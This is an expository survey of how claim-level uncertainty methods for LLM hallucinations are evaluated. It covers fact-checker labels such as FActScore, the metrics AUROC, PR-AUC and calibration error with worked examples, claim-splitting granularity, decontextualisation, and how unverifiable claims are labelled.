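# Correctness labels and benchmarks for claim-level uncertainty in long-form text

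## How claim-level uncertainty is scored

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that the text is true. Its false statements, called hallucinations, are hard to spot in a long answer because a few of them are mixed in with many true statements in the same fluent prose. Claim-level uncertainty quantification is a set of techniques for finding them. Each technique gives every statement in an answer an uncertainty score, so that a reader can check the doubtful ones and keep the rest. To test a technique, researchers also need to judge whether each statement is true.

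### From a biography to a score

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) developed the procedure using biographies in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*. In one example, a model responds to "Tell me a bio of Madonna" with a paragraph on her date and place of birth, record sales and awards, including an incorrect count of 20 Grammys.

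A second model, GPT-4 in this study, splits the paragraph into claims, which are short statements that someone can judge one at a time, such as "Madonna was born on August 16, 1958" or "Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards." The choice of how finely to split the text affects the results. An uncertainty method then gives each claim a confidence score. The method in this study uses the probabilities that the writing model assigned to its tokens, so the team first had to trace each claim back to the words it came from. For one model, Vicuna 13b, about 5% of claims had no clean match, and the team dropped them.

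A fact-checker labels each claim without access to the confidence scores. Fadeeva and colleagues used FActScore, a tool introduced by Min and colleagues in 2023. It retrieves Wikipedia passages, which the uncertainty method cannot access, and asks a language model whether they support the claim. A statistic then compares the confidence scores with the labels.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) represents a response as a set of claims c₁, …, c_N. Each claim cᵢ has a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1 and a label zᵢ, which is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. The statistic measures how well the confidences predict the labels.

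These five claims come from different biographies in the Fadeeva study. The original scores measure uncertainty, so a high score means doubt. Subtracting each score from 1 gives a confidence.

| Claim | Confidence | FActScore's label |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock directed "The Birds." | 0.999 | supported |
| Miles Davis began playing the trumpet at the age of 13. | 0.985 | supported |
| Tiger Woods is a professional golfer. | 0.724 | supported |
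| Marie Stopes died on October 20, 1958. | 0.181 | not supported |
| Heisenberg was appointed as the director of the Max Planck Institute. | 0.000 | not supported |

The confidence scores can come from several places. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, catalogue some thirty methods, most of which score only whole answers. Those in use for claims fall into four families:

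- Token probabilities: a claim gets a low score if the model gave low probability to the words that express it.
- Agreement among samples: the model answers the same prompt several times, and a claim scores high if the other answers also contain it.
- Asking the model: a follow-up prompt asks whether the claim is true, or how sure the model is.
- Trained probes: a small classifier learns from labelled examples to recognise false claims in the model's internal activity.

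Vashurin and colleagues ruled out the second family for claims because a fresh sample may never mention the claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) did use it for claims in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They checked each claim against ten further answers to the same prompt, and the method ranked claims well above chance for all five models they tested. Fresh samples evidently mention the same facts often enough for the comparison to be informative.

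### Why there is no answer key

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) presents a benchmark made up entirely of tasks with only one correct output, such as multiplying two matrices or writing out the complement of a DNA strand. A program can therefore compare each entry in the answer with the corresponding entry in an answer key and mark it wrong unless the two strings match exactly.

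A generated biography can't be reliably scored against a reference biography, because two accurate biographies may have few facts in common and a claim missing from the reference may still be true. The labels therefore have to be attached to the claims a particular model wrote, and each new model's text has to be labeled from scratch. Fadeeva and colleagues gave four models the same 100 English prompts. Jais 13b's biographies yielded 1,407 claims, while GPT-3.5-turbo's yielded 3,875. FActScore labeled 71% of Mistral 7b's claims and 89% of GPT-3.5-turbo's as supported.

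Labelling claims by hand is slow. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) found in *MUCH* that people label roughly 350 claims an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 36 hours to label the 12,723 claims in the Fadeeva study's four English sets. It would probably take longer, since the *MUCH* annotators judged fragments of very short answers and were given the relevant Wikipedia page. Automatic labelling is far cheaper, which is the main reason automatic fact-checkers supply most of the labels in the field. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) paid about $100 to have GPT-4o label one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts.

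One shortcut is to label one model's text carefully once and then have other models score it. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had people label 1,908 sentences from 238 passages that GPT-3 had written. They tried scoring the sentences with GPT-3's own token probabilities and with those of "proxy" models such as LLaMA, which they could run themselves. The proxy computes the probability it would have given each token in GPT-3's passage if it had been generating the text.

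Fadeeva and colleagues object that this biases the evaluation, because LLaMA, the proxy, would have responded to the same prompt with different facts and wording. A low probability may therefore reflect unfamiliar wording rather than a doubtful fact. They instead let each model generate its own text and labeled each text anew.

The results in *SelfCheckGPT* mostly bear the objection out. On a measure of finding false sentences where random guessing scores 0.73, GPT-3's own average token probability reached 0.83 and LLaMA's only 0.75. Two other proxies, GPT-NeoX and OPT-30B, were close to guessing. Manakul and colleagues gave much the same explanation, that different models have different habits of writing. (In fairness to them, they offered proxies as a stopgap for commercial models that hide their probabilities, and were not trying to measure how well LLaMA's uncertainty works on LLaMA's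 own text.)

But the objection applies more to some methods than to others. When Manakul and colleagues used entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible next tokens regardless of which one the text contains, LLaMA matched GPT-3 at 0.81. The comparison slightly favors LLaMA, because GPT-3's interface revealed only its top five tokens. Trained probes transfer between models even better. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five models and tested each on the other models' texts. The AUROC (defined below) was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model results. Their probes score names, dates and citations, and they did not test whether the finding holds for whole claims. A probe that reads another model's text also detects only falsehood in general, not whether the model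 that wrote the text was unsure.

Dentan and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks often force the developer of a new method to regenerate the data and re-implement every competing method. *MUCH* therefore provides fixed, labeled texts, along with the 24 highest token scores at every position from the models that wrote them. Anyone can use it to test a new probability-based method without a proxy or new labels. However, the texts come from four small models, and the answers average under 25 tokens, much shorter than a biography.

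### AUROC, PR-AUC and calibration error

Suppose a text contains five claims with these confidence scores and labels: 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.80 (wrong), 0.60 (correct), 0.30 (wrong).

The most common statistic is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler reading than its name. Pick one correct claim and one incorrect claim at random; AUROC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence:

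AUROC = P(pᵢ > pⱼ | zᵢ = 1, zⱼ = 0), with ties counting half.

Suppose three correct claims have confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong claims have 0.80 and 0.30. Matching each correct claim with each wrong one makes six pairs, and a pair is in order if the correct claim has the higher confidence. The wrong claim at 0.30 is below all three correct claims, so its three pairs are in order. The wrong claim at 0.80 is below 0.95 and 0.90 but above 0.60, so two of its pairs are in order. The score is the share of pairs in order, which is five of six, or 0.83. Random confidences would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Some benchmarks allow pairs of claims from different texts, while others require both claims to come from the same text.

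Published values for claims are mostly lower than this. Bouchard and colleagues tested five models on two prompt sets, and the best method in each combination scored between 0.67 and 0.80. The best scorers of the two leading types were less than 0.01 apart in every combination. Researchers rely on differences of that size when they say that one method beats another.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well low confidence identifies incorrect claims. To compute it, we flag claims one at a time, starting with the least confident. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong claims flagged so far. In the example, the first flagged claim (0.30) is wrong, so precision is 1 at a recall of one half. The second (0.60) is correct. The third (0.80) is wrong, so precision is two thirds at full recall. Averaging the precision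 at the two wrong claims gives 0.83, which equals the AUROC by coincidence.

The two figures have different baselines. For PR-AUC, chance level is the share of incorrect claims, which is 0.40 here and varies with the data. In the tests by Shelmanov and colleagues, random scores got 0.29 on biographies and 0.10 on texts about films, because the model made fewer mistakes about films. Their trained probe got 0.66 on biographies and 0.47 on films, but relative to chance it did about twice as well on films. PR-AUC is also awkward for comparing models, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors, which tends to lower every method's score.

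Both statistics depend only on how the confidences rank the claims. Dividing all five confidences by ten would change neither statistic, but a correct claim would then have a stated confidence of 0.095, and a reader who took that number literally would reject it. Calibration error measures this kind of mismatch between confidence and correctness. Amit and colleagues give the standard method for computing the expected calibration error, which is to sort the claims into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct claims, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims.

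ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With two bins split at 0.5, the lower bin holds only the claim at 0.30, which is wrong, so the gap is 0.30. The upper bin has an average confidence of 0.81, and three of its four claims are correct, so the gap is 0.06. The average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin, gives an error of 0.11. After the confidences are divided by ten, all five claims fall in the lower bin, where the average confidence is 0.07 and 60% of the claims are correct, so the error is 0.53.

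Real methods can also rank claims well while being poorly calibrated. A scorer based on the PageRank algorithm, tested by Bouchard and colleagues, ranked claims best in two of ten combinations of model and prompt set while its calibration error stayed above 0.6. Because of this mismatch, Vashurin and colleagues recommend converting raw scores to confidences before showing them to users. They fit the conversion on a held-out set of outputs whose quality is already known, so applying it to claims requires correctness labels for tuning the confidences as well as for grading them.

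All three statistics are computed as if the labels were correct, so a method gets credit for agreeing with a wrong label. For the Heisenberg claim in the table, FActScore marked the claim unsupported and the method gave it a confidence of zero, which counts in the method's favour. But the human annotators judged the claim true, since Heisenberg did become director of the Max Planck Institute for Physics and Astrophysics.

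One such labeling error can change the AUROC substantially in a small set. If the fact-checker misses the evidence for the correct claim at 0.60 and labels it wrong, the AUROC of the five claims rises from 0.83 to 1.00. If it makes the same mistake on the claim at 0.90 instead, the AUROC falls to 0.67, even though the confidence scores are the same in all three cases. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues therefore distinguish the AUROC on true labels from the AUROC on estimated labels in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). For free text, the results tables contain the AUROC on estimated labels.

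## What counts as one claim

AUROC, PR-AUC and calibration error are all calculated over claims, so their values depend on how the text is divided into claims. Most researchers start from the "atomic fact" that Min and colleagues introduced with FActScore. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) restates it as a short sentence conveying one piece of information.

That leaves open how small a piece should be. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, discuss the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban." It divides naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists." They conclude that splitting has no clear endpoint and leave atomicity out of their quality tests. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer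 Look at Claim Decomposition*, take a stricter rule from Bertrand Russell's philosophy, that a claim states one property of an individual or one relation between two individuals. Yet none of the methods they tested split Alfred Hitchcock's date of death into day, month and year.

In practice, the splitter's prompt determines what counts as one claim, and *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes the procedure as "always underspecified." Two prompts published in August 2026 contain opposite rules. The one in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) requires splitting a conjunction whenever its parts could receive different labels. The one in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) requires listing several objects in one fact if they share a subject and a verb.

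### One sentence, several scores

The sentence "Marie Curie, a Polish-born physicist, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912" contains one error, because Curie won her second prize in 1911. Splitting every conjunction gives four claims: Curie was born in Poland, she was a physicist, she won a Nobel Prize in 1903, and she won one in 1912. Three of the four are right. A coarser splitter produces two claims, that Curie was a Polish-born physicist and that she won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912, and only the first is right.

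The sentence's accuracy falls from 75% to 50% although its wording is unchanged, and the chance level for PR-AUC rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The sentence contributes three correct–incorrect pairs to the AUROC in the first case and one in the second.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid the choice by giving partial credit. Their system, TriQua, stores a core fact, such as Curie winning a Nobel Prize, and attaches details such as the year as separate "qualifiers." A wrong year loses one unit of credit, but the core fact still counts. On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, the average error in a text's factuality score was 0.082 with this method and 0.092 when each fact and its qualifiers were graded as a whole. This comparison favours finer counting, because the human scores were themselves shares of atomic facts. Uncertainty work faces a further difficulty, because a qualifier such as "1912"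 is neither true nor false on its own.

To measure the effect of splitting on a larger scale, Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters over the same 6,000 biographies, which twelve models had written about 500 people. Depending on the splitter, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average share that FActScore marked as supported from 24% to 35%. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT with every splitter except one based on a grammatical parser, with which ChatGPT scored 36.8% and GPT-4 35.6%.

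These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Only the parser-based splitter gave 24%, while all the splitters that prompted a language model gave between 33% and 35%. The coarsest and finest of these both gave 33.0%, although the finest produced twice as many claims. Over thousands of texts, finer splitting increased the numbers of right and wrong claims by about the same factor. But the choice of splitter still changed the ranking of models with similar scores. Alpaca 65B led InstructGPT by four points under the finest splitter and trailed it slightly under the coarsest.

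Granularity can also change which uncertainty method looks best. Bouchard and colleagues scored the same answers by sentence and by claim. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the grader marked 46% of sentences and 72% of claims correct, and the best AUROC was 0.68 for sentences and 0.80 for claims. One family of methods compares each sentence or claim with new answers to the original prompt. Another turns the sentence or claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and checks whether the replies agree. The first family had a higher AUROC on claims (0.79 versus 0.65), but the two tied at 0.68 on sentences.

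Their explanation is that small claims make poor questions. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" yields the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but "comedian" is an equally correct answer, so disagreement no longer indicates an error. The full sentence lists all her professions, so its question has one complete answer. The comparison is imperfect because each sentence got two questions and each claim only one, but the lead on claims is too large to ignore when someone reports that one family beats the other.

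### Claims that go wrong

A fact-checker can mislabel a compound claim even when it has the right evidence. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes three-part claims that a checker marks as supported because strong support for two parts outweighs a contradiction of the third. The coarse version of the Curie sentence could be mislabeled in the same way, because there is plenty of evidence that she won two Nobel Prizes.

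Splitting can also introduce errors. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) inspected cases that a checker had judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly after splitting, and found four kinds of error: missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning. In one of their examples, about the Russian fighter aircraft Sukhoi Su-57, FActScore's splitter produced "One factor is its performance in combat situations," which omits what it is a factor in. It also produced a claim that the aircraft's success depends on "a variety of factors," which is too vague to check. VeriScore, a splitter designed to extract only verifiable claims, extracted nothing from the sentence about success.

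Repeated claims are a less obvious problem. If a splitter lists "Curie was a physicist" three times, the sentence goes from three right out of four to five right out of six, and an uncertainty method gets credit for the same easy judgement three times. Exact copies are rare. Metropolitansky and Larson removed only 452 from 73,681 claims. Overlapping claims are more common. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's splitter often restates earlier information and adds a detail, so one mistake can make several claims wrong. Liu and colleagues count a repeated unit once, which brought their scores slightly closer to human scores with all five models they tried.

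Splitters also invent claims. From a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees, the parser-based splitter produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." If the checker labels such a claim wrong, the error counts against the model even though the model never made the claim. Wanner and colleagues recommend using a language model to check whether the source sentence supports each claim, and discarding the unsupported ones. With FActScore's splitter, this raised the score of ChatGPT's biographies from 52% to 60% while removing only about 2% of the claims. Refusals probably explain much of the increase, because the data include replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information," from which a splitter can get claims only by inventing them.

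Metropolitansky and Larson compared four splitters, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators first marked which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. GPT-4o then ran each splitter and graded the results with separate prompts.

| Splitter | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the source | Verifiable content captured | Sentences without facts left alone |
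|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |

DnD produced nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers, but about 3,000 of them did not follow from the source text. Almost all of VeriScore's claims did, but it missed close to half of the checkable content, so an uncertainty method graded on its claims would not be tested on that half. Claimify balanced accuracy and coverage best, though on a test that its designers wrote. They checked the grader by hand and disagreed with it in five of 80 cases about whether a claim followed from the source text.

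Human ratings of splitters are less common. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three of the co-authors rated claims from 429 sentences without knowing which of four splitters had produced them. They rated their own splitter about as complete as the others and high on the remaining criteria, including clarity and the absence of duplicates.

### Making a claim stand alone

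Nobody can check the claim "He won it in 1994" without knowing who won what. Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that it stands alone, usually by replacing pronouns and adding a name, place or date from the surrounding text. Some splitters do this while splitting, and others do so in a separate step.

A claim can be ambiguous even when it gives a person's full name. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The text is about a Swedish footballer, but a fact-checker can find support for the claim in a page about someone else with the same name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the mix-up. Adding her date of birth and club as well would force the checker to confirm details that most pages about her leave out. Gunjal and Durrett therefore ask for the rewrite that identifies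 the person while remaining compatible with as many supporting documents as possible.

Gunjal and Durrett measured both risks. To test for too much context, they took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers, split them further and rewrote the pieces with two prompts, one cautious and one freer. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album, which also asserts that the album is a compilation. When a rewrite added a second fact like this, GPT-4 wrote an article supporting everything in the answer except that fact. If the checker accepted the original claim but rejected the rewrite, the added fact had changed the label. This happened to 3.9% of claims with the cautious prompt and 13.4% with the freer one. After reading these cases, Gunjal and Durrett judged many of the additions necessary, which left 1.7% and 9.6% of claims with unnecessary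 additions that changed the label. At the higher rate, about three labels would be at risk in a biography of 33 claims.

To test the opposite risk, they used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. The checker had to match the human label and find its support on the right person's page. It did both for 69% of the claims as first split and for 73% to 76% after rewriting. Among claims that people had marked unsupported, its accuracy rose from 22% to at most 39%, so it still accepted most of them. The set contains only ambiguous names, so the checker should do much better on ordinary biographies.

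Metropolitansky and Larson object to judging by eye whether a claim has enough context. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" looks incomplete, but the reference to the Florida recount that follows leaves only one plausible court. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith was talking only about electric vehicles, a search may turn up his opposition to regulation in other areas. They instead compare the verdict on a claim with the verdict on a version that includes all the available context. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and 13.0% of DnD's. Some of these differences may be noise, since each version triggered its own searches.

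Rewriting a claim can also add content that the model didn't state. Gunjal and Durrett's method relies on GPT-4's knowledge to decide whether a name is ambiguous, which Metropolitansky and Larson criticise because it can introduce new errors. Claimify puts inferred content in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]," and skips a sentence if its context can't resolve an ambiguity. In 2026, Liu and colleagues again found a trade-off between claims standing alone and following from the source, this time in GPT-4 answers about subjects such as business and virology. One model judged that VeriScore's claims stood alone more often than TriQua's (98.0% against 95.4%) but followed from the source less often (97.0% against 98.5%). On biographies, all the systems they compared exceeded 97% on both measures.

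### Whether splitting improves the labels

Splitting gives the fact-checker easier claims but also more chances to fail. Hu and colleagues put this as a comparison of two products. Splitting helps if

A(k_d) · (1 − E) > A(k_o) · (1 − e_r),

where A is the checker's accuracy at a given level of complexity, k_o the complexity of the original text and k_d that of the pieces. The term e_r is the error from a single search for evidence, and E is the combined error from splitting and from all the searches that follow.

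Suppose e_r is 0.05 and E is 0.15. If splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on pieces, its accuracy after accounting for these errors rises from 0.57 to 0.68. If splitting raises a strong checker's accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.90, its accuracy after the errors falls from 0.81 to 0.77. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms, but their results fit this pattern. On sentences from Wikipedia, FActScore's splitter raised the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts) of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 55% to 57%, but lowered that of a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80% to 71%.

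When a claim is split into pieces, each piece also needs its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06 when each piece had its own evidence. When the pieces reused the evidence for the whole claim, splitting barely changed F1 on the same data and lowered it by 0.07 on another dataset.

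These experiments all combine the verdicts on individual pieces into one judgement of the whole text, so a single bad piece can spoil the result. Claim-level benchmarks keep the verdicts separate, so the losses don't carry over directly. Instead, a bad piece stays in the data as a claim with a bad label.

### Models, people and rules

People also differ in how finely they split text into claims, which complicates using human splitting as a standard for comparison. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compares ChatGPT's splits with manual ones for 277 sentences. The number of claims differed for 66 sentences, and ChatGPT made more claims in 48 of those. Where the numbers matched, the wording was mostly the same, with a word overlap of 0.88. Wanner and colleagues, however, split two sentences by hand more finely than the automatic methods did, and every method missed many of their claims.

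The examples in a language model's prompt can affect how it splits text into claims. When Wanner and colleagues replaced FActScore's example splits with their own finer ones, the average number of claims per biography rose from 33 to 44. Rewording the instruction while keeping the examples hardly changed that average.

Fixed rules split text predictably but clumsily. The parser-based splitter picks out verbs and their subjects and objects, and a language model then rewrites the fragments as sentences. The source sentence supported only 86% of its claims, compared with 96% to 98% for the splitters that simply prompted a model with the sentence. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil." Rules do provide a record of which words each claim came from, which some uncertainty methods need.

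### Tracing a claim back to its words

A method that compares sampled answers needs only a claim's text, but one based on token probabilities also needs the claim's original tokens. A language model that splits text into claims freely doesn't preserve those tokens. For example, the word "was" in "Curie was a physicist" doesn't appear in the Curie sentence.

The two prize claims also show how averaging can obscure a low probability on the one word that matters. They share the words "won Nobel Prizes in" and differ only in the year. Suppose the model gave each shared word a probability of 0.9, "1903" also 0.9 and "1912" only 0.3. Averaging over the five words gives confidences of 0.90 and 0.78, which reduces the gap from 0.6 between the years to 0.12 between the claims.

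Low probabilities on the shared words may also be unrelated to whether a claim is true. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three things a model can be unsure about: which topic to mention next, how to phrase it, and which piece of information to give. The model might have written "received" instead of "won," or mentioned Curie's teaching first, but neither choice affects whether 1912 is right. Their method, claim-conditioned probability, is meant to measure only the third kind of uncertainty.

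Decontextualisation, which rewrites each claim so that it can be understood alone, makes it harder to match claims to tokens in the original text. If the splitter replaces "she" with "Marie Curie," the name's tokens are in an earlier sentence, and someone must decide whether they belong to the claim. If the splitter adds a detail from its own knowledge, that detail has no tokens in the text, so the checker labels content that has no probability from the writing model.

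Some systems avoid the problem by never rewriting the text. PropSegmEnt, which Wanner and colleagues mention, marks the words of a sentence that belong to each claim, and the segmenter in *MUCH* splits the original answer by fixed rules. The resulting fragments may not read as sentences or make sense alone, which makes them harder to label.

When claims are freely rewritten, researchers drop those they can't match to the original text. Fadeeva and colleagues dropped about 5% of Vicuna's claims this way. Dropping an invented claim does no harm, but heavily reworded claims and claims assembled from several sentences are also hard to match, and those may well be wrong more often than simple ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are wrong and 50 can't be matched. If all 50 were wrong, a quarter of the errors would be excluded before any method was graded. A sampling method can score unmatched claims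 but a probability method can't, so a comparison of the two has to leave those claims out for both.

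## Supported, false and unverifiable claims

Once a text is in pieces, each claim needs a label, and AUROC, PR-AUC and calibration error accept only two: correct or incorrect. A fact-checker compares a claim with documents, and that comparison has more than two possible outcomes. A two-way label therefore merges four separate notions:

- The claim is true.
- The evidence at hand supports it.
- The evidence at hand contradicts it.
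- Nobody could check it against any evidence, because it is an opinion, a piece of advice or vague praise.

A checker labels a claim supported or contradicted based on the documents it retrieved, so the label may not match whether the claim is true. A true claim may have no supporting document, and an inaccurate web page may support a false one. Researchers usually call a claim unverifiable if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. This includes claims that no evidence could settle, such as "Curie was an inspiring woman," and facts that the retrieved documents don't mention.

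### Reading "not supported" as "false"

FActScore has only one label for everything that lacks support. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, call a claim not supported if Wikipedia "either contradicts or does not contain any evidence" for it. They do not equate this with falsehood. They ask whether a source that readers trust supports the claim, and they avoid treating truth as a single global matter. The equation comes in when Fadeeva and colleagues use these labels as the ground truth for uncertainty scores, whose purpose is to find false claims. That step needs an argument, which would run as follows:

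1. The claim is definite enough to be either true or false.
2. If it is true, the source contains evidence for it.
3. If the source contains evidence for it, the checker finds that evidence and reads it correctly.
4. The checker found no support.
5. Therefore the claim is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The source has no evidence for the claim (premises 3 and 4), so the claim isn't true (premise 2) and is therefore false (premise 1). But premise 2 is wrong, because every source is incomplete and a claim can be true even if the source has no evidence for it.

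How strongly a claim's absence from Wikipedia counts against it depends on the kind of claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a search engine that writes answers with a language model. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In another seven, annotators read the whole page and found no mention of it. One of these seven claims was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her page nor the film's mentions this, which is good evidence against the claim because such pages normally list film roles. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated money to charities. His page doesn't mention this either, but that is weaker evidence, since many actors give to charity without it being recorded on Wikipedia.

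Min and colleagues also tested premise 2 directly. They took 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had written about little-known people and searched the whole web for them. Three turned out to have support, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists and Wikipedia did not mention. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage is high. That seems fair for ChatGPT in 2023, which made many mistakes about such people, but the conclusion doesn't carry over to better models. Let π be the share of a model's claims that are true and c the share of true claims that the source documents, and suppose that no false claim finds support. The share of unsupported claims that are really false is then

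(1 − π) / (1 − πc).

Suppose the source supports 90% of true claims (c = 0.9). If a model is right 60% of the time, 87% of its unsupported claims are false, so labelling them all as errors is fairly accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time, only 34% of its unsupported claims are false, so most of the claims labelled as errors are true even though the source is the same.

Recent data look much more like the second case. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 were on subjects that Wikipedia covered. For those, a second model classified 68.4% of the claims as supported by Wikipedia, 1.2% as contradicted and 30.5% as neither. A two-way label would mark the last two groups, nearly a third of the claims, as "incorrect."

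The set of articles began with one about the engineer Vannevar Bush and grew by following links. Wikipedia supported 94% of claims in articles one link away and 56% in those six links away. Over that distance, the share it neither supported nor contradicted rose from 4% to 43%, while the contradicted share never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski infer that the model does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evaluation can't verify many of its correct ones. The data don't establish this, because a page too thin to confirm a detail is usually too thin to refute an invented one. The contradicted share would stay low whether or not false claims became more common. If the judge's labels are right, the true error rate in the random sample is between 1.2% and 31.7%, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are false.

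Checking undecided claims by hand resolves some of them. For *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two people examined 570 claims that the checker could not decide. On average across four models, 57% were factual, ranging from 51% for Llama 3.1 405B to 68% for GPT-4o. A check of 15 undecided claims in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) was less conclusive. Two were too unspecific to check, and the full text of a retrieved page confirmed one. Further searching weakly contradicted one of the remaining 12 and left the other 11 undecided.

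### Van Gogh, Sagan and Heisenberg

Fadeeva and colleagues list some of the claims on which FActScore and their human annotators disagreed, each with a Wikipedia passage. Four appear below, with the uncertainty scores again converted to confidences.

| Claim | Wikipedia passage | FActScore | Annotators | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh was a pastor. | He prepared for a theology entrance examination and failed it. | true | false | 0.859 |
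| Sagan was a prolific writer. | He was an American astronomer and science communicator. | true | false | 0.999 |
| Hawking showed an early aptitude for science. | His schoolmates called him "Einstein," but he did not do well at first. | true | false | 0.815 |
| Heisenberg was appointed as the director of the Max Planck Institute. | He directed the Max Planck Institute for Physics and Astrophysics from 1960 to 1970. | false | true | 0.000 |

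Two annotators compared each claim with the Wikipedia article, and the final label was "supported" only if both agreed that the article supported it. One annotator's doubt was therefore enough to make a claim "false" in the original table, so "true" and "false" don't quite describe what the annotators decided.

The passage about Van Gogh doesn't contradict the claim that he was a pastor, since a man can fail an examination and still preach. He worked as a lay missionary among Belgian coal miners, but no church ever ordained him. The claim is false if "pastor" requires ordination and arguably true if it doesn't, so the confidence of 0.859 counts as a success under one set of labels and a failure under the other.

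The Sagan claim is true by any ordinary standard, because he wrote or edited more than 20 books. It would probably also pass the test for verifiable claims that *Think Through Uncertainty* takes from *FactBench*, even though "prolific" has no fixed threshold and might be considered an opinion. The test accepts evaluative words that have an objective basis, such as the number of books someone has written. "Sagan was a wonderful writer" would fail. The printed passage is unrelated to how much he wrote, so the annotators' label of "false" means at most that the passage doesn't support the claim. The method's confidence of 0.999 is entirely reasonable, although it looks like a bad mistake under that label.

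In the Heisenberg example, premise 3 of the argument fails because the checker either didn't retrieve the Wikipedia passage or misread it. The claim is also somewhat vague, since there are dozens of Max Planck Institutes. The Hawking passage contains evidence both for and against the claim, another possibility that a two-way label hides. The same table also includes a clearly false claim, which gives October 20 as the date of Marie Stopes's death, when she died on October 2, 1958.

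### How checkers label the leftovers

When a claim is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, some checkers remove it before checking, some give it a separate label, and others count it as an error.

| Checker | Claims it sets aside | Final labels | Checkable claim that the evidence doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, automatic version | none | supported, not supported | not supported |
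| SAFE | those not relevant to the question | supported, not supported | not supported |
| VeriScore | opinions, advice, fiction | supported, unsupported | unsupported |
| VERIFY | questions, instructions, disclaimers | supported, unsupported, undecidable | undecidable |
| LLMpedia | opinions, hypotheticals, instructions | supported, refuted, insufficient | insufficient |

FActScore's human annotators had a third label, "irrelevant," which depends little on whether a claim is true. They used it for sentences about the wrong person and for claims that build on an earlier unsupported one. For example, if a biography wrongly says that a singer appeared in a television programme, the further claim that the programme is a television show is irrelevant, although it is true. The published figures add up only if irrelevant claims are counted in the total, although the label's name suggests that they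 are left out. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to 85.4% and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to 64.5%.

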